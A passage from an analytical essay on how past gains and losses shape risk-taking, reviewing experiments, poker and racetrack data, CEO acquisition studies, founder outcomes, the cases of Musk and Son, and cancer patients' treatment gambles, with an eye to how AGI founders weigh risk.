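Cashing out resets Z to zero. With a paper gain of €1 and a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, losing €1 hurts by 1, compared with 2.25 after cashing out. As in Thaler and Johnson's editing rule, earlier winnings absorb later losses, but here they stop doing so once they are cashed out.

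The rule also implies that people will avoid staking more than they have won. Twelve participants had paper gains small enough for this to limit their stakes, and 11 of them stayed within the limit. Winners who had cashed out went back to staking about as much as they had in the first round. But losers who had cashed out staked €0.68, compared with €0.90 in the first round, so the loss apparently still affected them after it was settled.

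### The shape of the gamble

Two further experiments, with 304 participants in total, kept the procedure but changed the lottery. In one, people had an even chance of winning 2.33 times their stake. In the other, they had a five-in-six chance of winning 1.4 times their stake and otherwise lost it. All three lotteries had the same average return.

The realisation effect largely disappeared. In the even lottery, the difference between paper and cashed-out results was €0.08 after losses and −€0.03 after gains. In the lottery with frequent small wins, it was €0.05 after losses and zero after gains. None of the differences was statistically significant.

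The rule above suggests that this is because, when wins are small and losses large, a paper gain is too small to cover the next loss and a small win does little to make up for an earlier one. In the even lottery, people with paper losses who could no longer get back to even cut their stakes by €0.38 on average, while those who still could raised theirs by €0.11. The break-even effect predicts this pattern, but only 22 people were in this position and the difference was not significant.

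These results are weaker evidence against an effect than they may look. Only 37 people lost in the even lottery, too few to rule out an effect as large as the €0.16 in the first experiment. In the lottery with frequent small wins, people were staking between €1.60 and €1.80 of the permitted €2 by the third round, so they could not raise their stakes much further. The Kiel experiment gives some independent evidence that there is no effect, since its winners held paper gains on an even coin toss and did not reliably change their bets either.

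The effect also depends on whether people feel that an account is closed. In an online version, participants couldn't hand over cash, so they typed "closed" to move money between accounts. This version reproduced Imas's online result, but the result became unstable after modest changes to how the instructions connected the last round with the earlier ones.

Whether traders had cashed out therefore cannot by itself explain why the Chicago and Taiwan results differ. Paper gains and paper losses should both encourage risk, so the theory would fit only if Chicago's traders had left their losses open and settled their gains, while Taiwan's traders had done the reverse. The shape of the bets may have played some part. Someone who buys an option usually loses a small sum and occasionally wins a large one, and gambles of this kind produced the realisation effect. But market makers also sell options,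 which usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss.

### A game show and a racetrack

Laboratory experiments with €2 stakes don't show whether earlier gains and losses still matter when someone could win a life-changing sum. The television show *Deal or No Deal* provides some evidence. A contestant owns one of 26 sealed cases, each holding a different prize from a published list, and opens the others in stages. After each stage, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's case. The contestant can see which prizes remain and therefore knows the odds.

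Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, analysed the choices of game show contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Contestants became less averse to risk when the game had gone much worse or much better than they had expected, and those in between were the most cautious. The Chicago and Taiwan patterns can therefore both appear in the same game.

One Dutch contestant, Frank, had lost his last large prize, €500,000, earlier in the game. Near the end he had an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and the banker offered him €6,000, about €1,000 more than the gamble's average payoff. He refused and left with €10. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, accepting the offer was the better choice, whether he measured from zero or from the €10,000 he still hoped for. He took more risk than a shifted reference point alone would predict, at least for a person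 with typical tastes.

Unlike game-show contestants, who play once in front of an audience, the horse bettors in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking*, by Suhonen and Saastamoinen, made repeated choices. When they took more risk after gains, they mostly bet their winnings, which fits the idea that winnings cushion later losses. After losses they placed safer bets, although they still liked bets that could let them break even.

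This last finding affects how the other studies should be read, because people who want to recover a loss do not always take more risk. A safer bet may be enough. A researcher who looks only for increased risk-taking after losses would miss these people and might wrongly conclude that they had stopped counting the loss.

### Skilled poker players still chase losses

If skill or experience cured people of these habits, studies of students and casual bettors would be weak evidence about successful founders. Researchers can test this with poker records, which show both how well people play and when they stop. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) used matches on the site PokerStars from November 2016 to February 2017. In each match, two players each paid an entry fee and played until one had all the chips. Nobody could leave a match early with winnings, so starting another match was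 a separate decision to continue.

He took the 200 most frequent players in each of three versions of the game and grouped their matches into sessions, counting a new session after any break of an hour or more. He classed players as showing the house-money effect if they were significantly more likely to continue when ahead, and as chasers if they were significantly more likely to continue when behind.

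| Version | House-money players | Chasers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed, $3.50 entry | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| Fast, $3.50 entry | 6.5% | 15.0% |
| Fast, $60 entry | 9.0% | 6.5% |

Most players showed neither pattern clearly enough to count, but they may still have been affected, because the test often missed smaller differences. In simulations, it detected the difference in only about two in five players who continued 80 per cent of the time in one situation and 70 per cent in the other. It detected the difference in nearly all players when those rates were 85 and 65 per cent.

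Lambrecht measured skill with a version of the Elo rating from chess, which uses past results to estimate a player's chance of beating a given opponent. House-money players were less skilled, played less often and earned less than players without a clear pattern. Chasers were higher than that group on all three measures.

Chasing did not explain their success. Chasers won about 53.8 per cent of their matches when level or ahead and about 52.6 per cent when behind. The drop is small, but poker profits are thin after the site's fee, and Lambrecht estimated that the drop roughly halved the chasers' expected profit. The result held after he allowed for session length, so tiredness does not easily explain it. Players without a clear pattern won about as often when behind as when ahead.

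Lambrecht suggested that success may lead to chasing. A good player who is behind has often recovered before, so he has less reason to learn that chasing can fail and may overestimate his ability to recover again. Past success would then change his beliefs about the odds, and a reference point would also affect his play. Some chasers may be professionals who stop for the day once they have earned a set amount, but a sensible income target would not make them play worse when behind.

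The weaker players may also have stopped after losses because they realised that their opponents were better, or because they had run out of money in their accounts and were put off by having to add more. House-money players waited about 12 hours longer to start again after a losing session than after a winning one, while chasers showed no reliable difference.

Among players of the fast game, the share of chasers at $60 was less than half the share at $3.50, while the share of house-money players did not differ significantly. High-stakes players probably have more experience, but they also have more to lose in each match, and the effects of experience and stakes can't be separated using these records. At $3.50, the proportions of chasers were almost identical in the fast games and the standard game, even though skill matters more in the standard game. A player one standard deviation better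 than an opponent would win 53.6 per cent of standard matches, compared with 50.8 per cent of fast ones.

### What this predicts for unsold shares

A founder whose wealth is mostly unsold company shares has a large paper gain. If the realisation effect carries over, this founder should take more risk than an equally rich and confident founder who has sold the same shares for cash. The difference should be greatest for gambles with the company itself, because these fall most naturally into the same mental account as the gain. After a sale, the founder should treat the money more like other savings.

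Comparing founders who sold with founders who held on would be a poor test. Those who hold on may do so because they expect the company to grow, and the same optimism would make them take more risk. Better evidence would come from founders who had to cash out at a time someone else chose, as long as the deal didn't much change their plans or their control over the next venture.

The kind of gamble also matters. In the rerun, paper gains had no detectable effect in the lottery with a five-in-six chance of winning, which comes closest of the lotteries to a venture that will probably go well but might end in catastrophe. A founder who sees AGI as a long shot with an enormous prize faces a gamble closer to the lottery where the effect did appear, if the founder thinks of failure as losing the investment and not as a disaster.

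All of these predictions extrapolate from hours or days to years. The laboratory participants made their next choice minutes after seeing a result, the traders after lunch, and most of the poker players within a day or so. A founder may hold shares for a decade and check their value every morning. Over that time, the founder may come to see that wealth as normal, so that a fall in the share price feels like an ordinary loss, no longer softened by the unsold gain.

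## Executives and founders after a success

Company records show executives' decisions over years, a longer period than laboratory experiments or trading days cover. A chief executive whose acquisition of one company went well may buy another, and the stock market reacts to each purchase within days. The earlier success could encourage the next purchase through the house-money effect, or by making the executive believe the purchase is safer than it is. Acquisition researchers have mostly looked for that mistaken belief, a form of overconfidence.

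### Chief executives who keep buying companies

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008), Billett and Qian compared chief executives' first acquisitions with their later ones. According to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, they studied deals between public companies from 1980 to 2002 and judged each by the stock market's reaction to its announcement. On average, first deals left the buyer's value roughly unchanged, while later deals lowered it by 1.5 per cent.

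Executives were more likely to acquire another company if their earlier deals had done well, but a good record did not make the later deals better for shareholders. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. An executive who expected a deal to damage the company would have had a reason to sell shares instead.

Billett and Qian explained this by self-attribution, the habit of crediting good results to one's own ability when luck played a large part. They thought that a company's performance after an acquisition was probably due to chance. If so, a successful first deal is weak evidence of the buyer's skill, and an executive who treats it as proof will overpay for later ones.

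Later deals could disappoint for other reasons. An executive who buys several companies presumably starts with the most promising one, so the quality of the targets would fall even if the executive's confidence stayed the same. Boards may also scrutinize a successful buyer's deals less. Market reactions to earlier and later deals are hard to compare, because investors use an executive's history to anticipate further deals. The reaction to a first deal may include the expected effect of later ones, so by the fifth deal the share price may already reflect part of the damage.

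Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, also found a link between overconfidence and acquisition returns. But one of their two measures of overconfidence was the number of deals an executive had already made, which cannot show whether the executive was so active because of success or for some other reason.

In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick published a study of the premiums in 106 large acquisitions, meaning how much each buyer paid above the target's market value. Premiums were higher when the buying company had recently done well, when the press had recently praised its chief executive, and when the executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. The link was stronger when the board was less able to object, because it had many company insiders or because the chief executive also chaired it. Shareholders lost more when these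 signs of hubris and the premiums were higher.

A greater taste for risk might lead an executive to buy more companies, but it gives them little reason to pay more for the same one. An executive who overestimates what they can do with a company does have a reason to pay more for it. However, an acquirer that has done well also has more cash and more highly valued shares to spend, so recent success could raise premiums even if the executive's beliefs and taste for risk stay the same.

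### Separating belief from a taste for risk

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) looked for overconfidence in how chief executives managed their own money. Large companies pay executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Executives cannot sell these options or legally bet against their own company's shares, and much of their wealth and career already depends on the company. A cautious executive should therefore use the options once the share price has risen far enough, sell the shares and put the money elsewhere.

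Some executives delay exercising stock options that are already profitable. Malmendier and Tate called an executive a "Longholder" if he had at least once kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40 per cent above the exercise price. Their sample covered 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

| | Longholders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Years with at least one acquisition | 108 of 662 (16.3%) | 343 of 3,249 (10.6%) |
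| Average change in the buyer's share price around a bid | −0.90% | −0.12% |

The odds that a Longholder would make an acquisition in a given year were 1.65 times those of other executives. On average, Longholders gained nothing by waiting compared with cashing in a year earlier and buying a fund that tracked the stock market, which makes it less likely that they knew something investors did not. The extra acquisitions also came mainly from Longholders who had lost by waiting, although the difference between them and the Longholders who had gained could be due to chance.

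A simple tolerance of risk does not explain the results well either. An executive who did not mind risk would make every deal that was worth its price on average and refuse the others, so investors should welcome the bids. But Longholders' deals looked bad to investors. The same reasoning applies to house money, which in the earlier $100 example made people less timid but did not lead them to take bets that lose money on average.

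Executives could also behave like Longholders because they seek risk, for instance if anything short of an ambitious goal feels like a loss to them. Malmendier and Tate answered that such executives would have no particular reason to prefer paying for acquisitions in cash or to buy companies in unrelated industries, as Longholders tended to do. The evidence for this answer is weaker than the rest of their case. The preference for cash was clear only when the buyer's own shares looked cheap for its industry. Longholders were much more likely than others to buy in unrelated industries, but the difference between this result and the one for purchases in their own industry could be due to chance.

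Executives may also gain from deals that cost their shareholders money, since running a bigger company can bring more pay and prestige. But an executive who knew a deal would lower the share price would want to cash in first, and the Longholders were holding on. Overconfidence fits both their investments and their acquisitions. Psychologists have found that people are most overconfident about outcomes they are committed to and think they control, and Malmendier and Tate point out that a merger meets both conditions.

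Later work supports this reading of the measure. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared it with assessments of executives' characters and abilities. Longholders had many of the traits usually associated with overconfidence and scored lower on general ability.

In one comparison, every executive had seen the share price rise by at least 67 per cent by the time an option had five years left. The odds of making an acquisition were 1.62 times as high for executives who kept the option as for those who had exercised it. Both groups had a past gain, so having one cannot explain the difference.

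But the executives who held on had left their gain on paper, while the others had cashed it out, so the realisation effect would predict the same pattern. In the second comparison, Malmendier and Tate looked at Longholders only after an option had reached the end of its life, when executives nearly always exercise it and sell the shares. Their odds of an acquisition were still 1.48 times those of others, though the evidence was weaker, and the market reaction to their bids was worse, at −1.60 per cent. So the extra acquisitions do not seem to depend on that particular gain staying on paper, although these executives may have held other options.

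This research identifies overconfidence better than it identifies its source. Longholders may have been overconfident long before they succeeded. Billett and Qian followed changes from one deal to the next, which addresses the effect of success more directly, but they had less evidence to distinguish a changed belief from better opportunities or a more lenient board.

*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) reports that overconfident CEOs earn more from acquisitions during takeover waves, because they move before their competitors. When the best targets go to whoever acts first, an overconfident executive may gain more from speed than he loses by misjudging the odds.

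### What happens after an award

A company's success depends on its opportunities as well as its leader, so it is hard to tell from company results how success changes the leader. Prizes for chief executives allow a cleaner comparison. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) collected national awards from 1975 to 2002, including *Business Week*'s best-manager lists. They compared each winner with another executive who had been about as likely to win, judging by public information about both executives and their companies.

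Prizewinners tend to have had an unusually good year, so an average year afterwards looks like a decline. The comparison with matched executives was needed to allow for this, and the winners still did worse. Over the next three years their companies' shares returned 15 to 26 per cent less, depending on the method. The winners' pay rose through shares and options, not cash. They wrote more books and joined more outside boards as they won more awards, and they had lower golf handicaps than executives who had not won. Their companies also became more likely to report profits that exactly matched analysts' forecasts, which suggests that someone had managed the figures.

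None of these outcomes measures risk-taking. An executive who is writing a book may neglect the company without taking more risks with it, and the awards study has no record of how likely winners thought their next project was to succeed. The matching may also have missed traits such as charisma, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* notes could both attract the press and produce erratic results. The article also quotes Malmendier's half-serious suggestion that the magazines might just be good at picking people who are about to do badly.

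The rise in pay and fall in performance after an award occurred only in companies with weak protection for shareholders, although executives at those companies were no more likely to win awards. Hayward and Hambrick's findings on premiums are consistent with this. A board that can refuse a leader's plans seems to limit the damage after a success, but founders who control most of their company's votes do not have such a board.

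### Firms that miss their targets and firms that beat them

Research on performance targets starts from failure and seems to reach the opposite result. In a 1987 study of how managers think about risk, James March and Zur Shapira reported that managers considered risks more justified when they were failing to meet a target than when the target was safe. In 1998 Henrich Greve tested a similar idea on American radio stations, for which changing the programme format is risky. Stations became less likely to change format as their audience rose above its previous level or that of comparable stations.

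A target of this kind works as a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's formula shows how one project can look attractive to a struggling firm and a very successful one but not to a firm in between. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $12 million or losing $10 million, and managers judge the result by how far it leaves the firm from its target. With the odds at face value, the scores are:

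| Position before the project | Score for leaving it | Score for taking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million below target | −17.07 | −14.79 | Take it |
| On target | 0 | −4.08 | Leave it |
| $2 million above target | 1.84 | −1.91 | Leave it |
| $20 million above target | 13.96 | 14.35 | Take it |

A firm that has only just reached its target becomes cautious, because a bad result would push it back below. A firm $20 million above its target can lose $10 million and still be above it, so loss aversion no longer discourages it from taking risks. March and Shapira proposed a model along these lines in 1992. They added that managers close to ruin may stop thinking about the target and focus on survival, which can make them cautious again.

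The two bodies of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. Greve's stations changed less as they did better, while prosperous companies buy others, but the first finding mostly concerns whether a firm's leaders see any need to change, and the second concerns what they do with spare money and freedom. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2015) combines the two by relating the prices that chief executives pay for companies to the executives' own celebrity and to performance targets. It describes celebrity as having drawbacks as well as benefits, because it puts new pressures on those who have just achieved it.

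Targets also tend to rise with success. A firm that doubles its profits will probably aim higher next year, and a founder who has built a company worth a billion dollars may start comparing it with companies worth a hundred billion. If the target rises as fast as the results, the founder is never far above it. The founder may then take risks for the same reason a failing firm does, while outsiders attribute those risks to confidence from past success.

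### How founders do the second time

Whether past success should make a founder more confident depends partly on how well it predicts the next company's success. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 American companies backed by venture capital, which is money from professional investors in young firms. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007.

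With other factors held equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding again, compared with 22 per cent for founders who had failed before and 21 per cent for first-time founders. (*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), a summary by one of the co-authors, gives older figures of 20 and 18 per cent for the last two groups.) Experience alone therefore seems to add little to a founder's chance of success.

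Part of successful founders' advantage in later ventures seems to be skill at choosing when and where to start. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 per cent eventually went public, compared with 18 per cent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again, and Gompers and colleagues found no sign that this was because they had become richer.

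Reputation may supply the rest. Engineers, suppliers and customers are readier to commit themselves to someone who has already succeeded, which makes success more likely even if the first one was luck. The quality of the investors points to one or both of these explanations. The table gives the predicted success rates of companies whose investors ranked in the top and bottom quarters for experience:

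| Founders' record | More experienced investors | Less experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| A founder had succeeded before | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| A founder had failed before | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First-time founders | 20.9% | 14.3% |

Experienced investors raised the success rate only for founders who had not succeeded before. They may have been better at spotting unproven talent, or at making introductions that a famous founder would not need.

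A successful founder thus has good reason to be about nine percentage points more confident than a beginner. Outsiders who see such a founder take a large risk cannot assume that success has distorted the founder's judgement. But about seven in ten of these founders still failed by this measure, so anyone who treats one success as proof that the next company will work is far too confident.

In the summary figures, about 12 per cent of founders whose first company succeeded started another venture-backed company in the sample, compared with about 7 per cent of those whose first company did not. This could mean that success encourages people to take another risk. It could equally mean that investors prefer to back founders who have already succeeded, since the records include only companies that found funding. Some founders also started their second company before the first had gone public,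 so the success had not yet happened when they took the new risk.

### Entrepreneurs are less averse to losses

Some people may take large risks because they have always been less bothered by the prospect of losing. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, compared 910 Dutch entrepreneurs with 397 managers and 981 other employees. They defined an entrepreneur as someone who had founded, inherited or taken over a company, helped to run it and owned at least 5 per cent of it. Managers are a useful comparison because they are similar to entrepreneurs in age, education and responsibilities.

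Entrepreneurs described themselves as the most willing to take risks, followed by managers and then employees. But when participants chose between gambles for real money, entrepreneurs and managers were about equally averse to risk, and employees were a little more averse. All three groups disliked unknown odds to a similar degree. Entrepreneurs stood out only in being less averse to losses, which the researchers measured by participants' willingness to accept small gambles that could end in a gain or a loss.

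A second experiment, with 697 entrepreneurs, 265 managers and 969 employees, supported the result. In one test, participants said how much they would pay for a fancy bread tray and how much they would accept to give one up. Loss aversion widens the gap between the two prices, and the gap was smallest among entrepreneurs. The test involved no gamble, so a difference in attitudes to chance cannot explain the smaller gap.

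Lower loss aversion could greatly increase the risk a person accepts. In the earlier $100 example, someone who measures gains and losses from what they hold has a risk threshold of about 21 per cent with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25. A factor of 1.5, used here only as an illustration, would raise the threshold to about 33 per cent. That is a larger increase than having just won the $100 produces, with no change in the reference point, the odds or the person's wealth.

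Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether less loss-averse people become entrepreneurs or whether running a company makes people less loss-averse. Some of the differences grew when the sample was restricted to more successful entrepreneurs. This could be because success reduces loss aversion or because low loss aversion helps people succeed. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the same founders' loss aversion before and after a sale.

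### Musk's investments after PayPal

Elon Musk's early career is often told as a series of ever larger bets, each made with the winnings from the one before. In February 1999 the computer maker Compaq bought his first company, Zip2, for about $307 million, and Musk received about $22 million. He put roughly $12 million of it into an online bank called X.com, which became part of the payments company PayPal. The auction site eBay bought PayPal in 2002 for $1.5 billion in shares.

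Musk has often said that he came away with about $180 million after tax and put $100 million into the rocket company SpaceX, $70 million into the electric-car maker Tesla and $10 million into the solar-panel company SolarCity. He has also said that he then had to borrow money to pay his rent.

Thaler and Johnson's editing rule gives people no extra reason to stake a whole gain, even on a fifty-fifty bet. Musk staked all of his, and he has since said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla at most about a one-in-ten chance each. If he believed this in 2002, success had not made him overconfident about his odds, and he may have thought rockets and electric cars were worth trying anyway. But he said this after both companies had succeeded, when remembering the odds as terrible makes the achievement more impressive.

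The timing does not fit a simple house-money explanation either. Musk founded SpaceX in the spring of 2002, before eBay agreed to buy PayPal, and he spent the proceeds from PayPal over several years. SpaceX's first three launches failed, the third in August 2008, and Tesla was running out of cash that autumn. Musk put in what he had left. By then he was far behind where he had been in 2002, so those payments look more like escalation of commitment or an attempt to break even than a gamble with winnings. SpaceX's fourth launch succeeded in September 2008, and NASA awarded the company a $1.6 billion contract in December.

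Musk had put more than half of his Zip2 money into X.com three years before the PayPal sale, when he had far less to fall back on. The sale gave him the means to make a larger bet, but he had already shown that he was willing to risk most of what he had.

### Son from Alibaba to OpenAI

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has had larger gains and losses than almost anyone. In 2000 SoftBank invested $20 million in the Chinese online marketplace Alibaba. The dot-com crash then erased about $70 billion of Son's paper wealth. When Alibaba went public in New York in September 2014, SoftBank's stake of about a third was worth roughly $75 billion.

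Son then raised almost $100 billion for his Vision Fund, which opened in 2017 with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund as its largest outside investor. The fund put billions into the office-rental company WeWork. When investors rejected WeWork's plan to go public in 2019, SoftBank led a rescue worth several billion dollars more, but WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Falling technology shares added to the losses. SoftBank lost about 3.2 trillion yen ($23 billion) between April and June 2022 alone.

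That August, Son said he was ashamed of how elated he had been by the fund's earlier profits. Few founders come closer to saying that success distorted their judgement. But he said it after a disaster, and his words do not show whether the profits had made him careless about losing money or too sure that he could pick winners.

SoftBank at first became more careful. It cut back sharply on new investments and sold most of its remaining Alibaba stake, which fits March and Shapira's idea that threatened firms concentrate on survival. By mid-2023 Son was talking about investing aggressively again. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which other investors would provide $10 billion. Later that year it sold its entire holding in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion to help pay for its plans, and in February 2026 it agreed to put another $30 billion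 into OpenAI.

Several reference points could explain these investments. If Son measured from 2000, he was still far ahead because of Alibaba, but if he measured from 2021, he had a large loss to recover. He had also sold an earlier Nvidia stake in 2019, before its shares multiplied in value, and may have counted the missed profit as a loss. Or he may have calculated that OpenAI was worth the price.

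Masayoshi Son was already making very large bets with borrowed money before the 2014 Alibaba gain that supposedly made him bold. In 2006, after his dot-com losses, SoftBank bought the Japanese arm of the mobile operator Vodafone for about $15 billion, most of it borrowed. In 2013 it paid about $21.6 billion for control of the American operator Sprint.

### Why the richest founders tend to be gamblers

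Both histories are biased by how people come to notice them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 founders stake everything on each new company, while the other 900 never risk more than they can spare. Each company has a one-in-four chance of multiplying the stake many times over. After two rounds, about six of the 100 bold founders have won twice and hold vast fortunes. The other 94 have lost everything at least once. Many of the cautious founders are comfortable, but none is among the richest.

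Nobody in the example changed, but to an observer who studied only the six, winning would seem to have made them bold. Each had won, risked everything, won again and was about to risk everything once more. The bold founders who lost would have made the next bet too if they had still had the money.

Musk and Son are famous because their bets paid off, so their histories cannot show what they would have done after losing everything. Their histories also cannot show whether equally rich people with more ordinary tastes would have made the same investments. Better evidence would come from founders whose fortunes diverged by luck. A researcher could compare founders who sold their companies shortly before a market crash with similar founders whose sales fell through because of it. If the researcher had also recorded what both groups thought of their next company's chances, the researcher could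 distinguish a change in belief from a change in willingness to lose.

Selection alone is reason to expect a high tolerance for risk among people who reach the top by staking most of what they have. For founders working on AGI, the cause of that tolerance still affects what might make them more careful. Better evidence about the danger might sway a founder whose success has led them to overestimate their odds, but one who has never much minded losing could accept the same evidence and go ahead.

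## Patients who choose between treatment gambles

Seriously ill patients sometimes choose an experimental treatment over a conventional one with more predictable results. They are gambling with the time they have left, whereas traders and founders gamble mostly with money. If people facing death take larger risks because they see death as a loss, founders who see ageing as a loss might do the same. But patients can also have good reasons to gamble that healthy people don't have.

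### Measuring from former health

Some patients choose riskier treatments as their condition declines, although expected utility theory predicts caution. In *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?*, Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman (2005) argued that the choice depends on the patient's reference point. A patient who still compares her prospects with her health before the diagnosis sees every realistic outcome as a loss. For her, conventional treatment means accepting a sure loss, while an experimental drug might reduce that loss.

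Rasiel and her co-authors also argued that reference points may take time to adjust after a new diagnosis. If so, a patient diagnosed last week should be more willing to gamble than one who has lived with the same prognosis for a year.

Clarke and Oakley (2024), in *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, expect most patients to judge treatment outcomes against their current health. Such patients would take risks to prevent further decline but would be cautious about attempts to improve. Clarke and Oakley argue that hope changes this, because a patient who makes recovery her goal comes to see anything short of it as a loss. Part of their evidence about goals comes from Pope and Schweitzer's analysis of 2.5 million putts by professional golfers. The golfers hit the ball harder when they needed the putt to make par, the expected score, than when it would put them one stroke under par.

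### Eighteen months or an even chance of three years

In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) asked 150 cancer patients in treatment to choose between "safe bets" and "hopeful gambles" with similar average survival. As Medical Xpress (2012) described the choice, the safe treatment would keep them alive for 18 months and no longer, while the gamble offered an even chance of three more years or none. Seventy-seven per cent of the patients preferred the gamble.

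This is the earlier $100 example with months in place of dollars. The table shows the guaranteed survival time that is worth as much as the gamble under Tversky and Kahneman's formula. The formula predicts that a patient will gamble if this figure is above 18 months.

| Patient measures from | Odds at face value | With probability weights |
|---|---|---|
| No further survival | 16.4 months | 13.5 months |
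| Three years, the best result on offer | 19.6 months | 21.3 months |
| 20 years, her expectation before the illness | 18.1 months | 19.7 months |

Both loss frames favour the gamble, as most patients did. But the effect is weak when losses are measured from former health, because the value curve is almost straight so far from the reference point. With the odds at face value, the gamble's advantage is worth less than three extra days of sure survival. Nearly all of the preference this frame still predicts comes from the probability weights, which shrink the even chance of the worse outcome to about 45 per cent. A modest goal close to what treatment can offer is therefore a better explanation of the patients' choices than former health, at least if a formula fitted to money also applies to survival.

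The 77 per cent figure alone can't show that illness made anyone bolder, because healthy people might give the same answer. The patients were also answering a survey, and none received the treatment they picked.

In a later experiment, *Quantifying Value of Hope*, 200 current or former cancer patients chose between treatments with different costs and chances of survival. They valued having a 5 or 10 per cent chance of living ten years, compared with having no such chance and a fixed survival of two, three or five years. Probability weighting could explain this preference without a loss frame. ISPOR's *How Much Is Hope Worth?* describes patients' preferences as "very diverse", and even in the 2012 survey nearly a quarter of respondents turned the gamble down.

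### Prospect theory measured in years of life

Researchers can also test the loss frame by giving healthy people a reference point. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, asked 80 business students in Rotterdam to imagine that they had 30 more years to live in full health, followed by a painless death. In some questions, they could take drugs that would add years to the 30. In others, they had a new disease and had to take one of two drugs that could shorten their lives. Each time, they chose between a certain change and a gamble with even odds, and the researchers adjusted the certain change until the student considered the two equally good.

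The researchers analysed the answers of 73 students, after excluding seven who had misunderstood a task. The median answers to four of the questions were:

| Gamble at even odds | Average result | Certain result judged equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 years or nothing | Gain of 5 years | Gain of 3.85 years |
| Gain 20 years or nothing | Gain of 10 years | Gain of 8.5 years |
| Lose 10 years or nothing | Loss of 5 years | Loss of 5.75 years |
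| Lose 20 years or nothing | Loss of 10 years | Loss of 13 years |

The students were cautious with gains, as prospect theory predicts, but also with losses. The median student would give up 13 years for certain to avoid an even chance of losing 20. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with its probability weights, predicts that they would give up only about eight. Just 6.4 per cent of the answers about losses favoured risk, and Attema and colleagues classified no student as risk-seeking in losses.

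Loss aversion was also weaker than it usually is for money. The median factor was 1.18, compared with the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found across many studies, and 44 of the 73 students had a factor above 1. The raw answers look less unusual, since the median student would risk losing about four years for an equal chance of gaining 8.5, roughly the two-to-one ratio that Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted for a $100 bet. Attema and colleagues used a different value function, which attributes part of the reluctance to gamble to a dislike of large losses, so 1.18 and 1.955 aren't strictly comparable.

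One explanation the researchers considered is that losing many years of life resembles financial ruin, which people seem to avoid even when they would gamble over smaller losses. Another is that the students ignored the 30 years and counted any remaining life as a gain. But a model built on that assumption fitted only one student better than prospect theory did, so the wording of the questions apparently did affect how the students judged the outcomes.

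Terminally ill people may choose differently from the students in this experiment, who were all sure of at least ten years. Attema and colleagues capped the losses at 20 years because earlier researchers had found that the possibility of immediate death distorts people's answers. In 1994 Verhoef and two co-authors fitted an S-shaped curve to people's choices between gambles over years of life. The curve implied that people seek risk below the survival time they aspire to and avoid it above that time. But Attema and colleagues pointed out that Verhoef and the co-authors had assumed the S-shape instead of testing it.

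Later work has not consistently found that people are cautious about health losses. *Gambling on others' health* reports two surveys from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic in which healthy people preferred to gamble to avoid falling ill. An illness that most people recover from may seem more like losing money than losing 20 years of life.

### A patient may have little to lose

Some patients' gambles make sense without any loss frame. Suppose a patient will live T years with ordinary care. A risky operation would either kill her at once or let her live L years. If she wants the longest survival on average, her risk threshold is

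1 − T/L

A patient who wants to maximise her expected survival, with six months left and ten years to gain, should accept up to a 95 per cent chance of dying in surgery. If she had 20 years left and could extend that to 30, she should accept no more than 33 per cent. A more cautious person, who values survival by the square root of its length, would accept up to about 78 and 18 per cent. In both cases the patient with less time takes far more risk, although nobody's reference point has changed.

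*Patient and clinician perspectives on clinical trials in transplant failure* reports interviews with people whose kidney transplants had failed or were failing. Several would not join a trial while the transplant still worked, because they feared losing what they had. One man on dialysis would consider a drug trial only "if you're dying and you were offered a groundbreaking treatment as a last resort".

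Having little to lose doesn't fully explain Lakdawalla and colleagues' result, because their gamble offered no extra survival on average. Choosing it is rational only if three years are worth more than twice as much to the patient as 18 months. That could be true if she wants to see a child finish school, or if a better drug might arrive in the third year. Philipson, one of Lakdawalla's co-authors, had argued in a 2010 working paper that heavy spending at the end of life is rational because hope makes each remaining year more valuable, according to the review *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*. A patient might also gamble because she overestimates her chance of living the full three years.

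### How to separate framing from time left

In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, which Clarke and Oakley retell, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the same programmes described by deaths, and only 22 per cent chose the certain one when told that 400 people would die.

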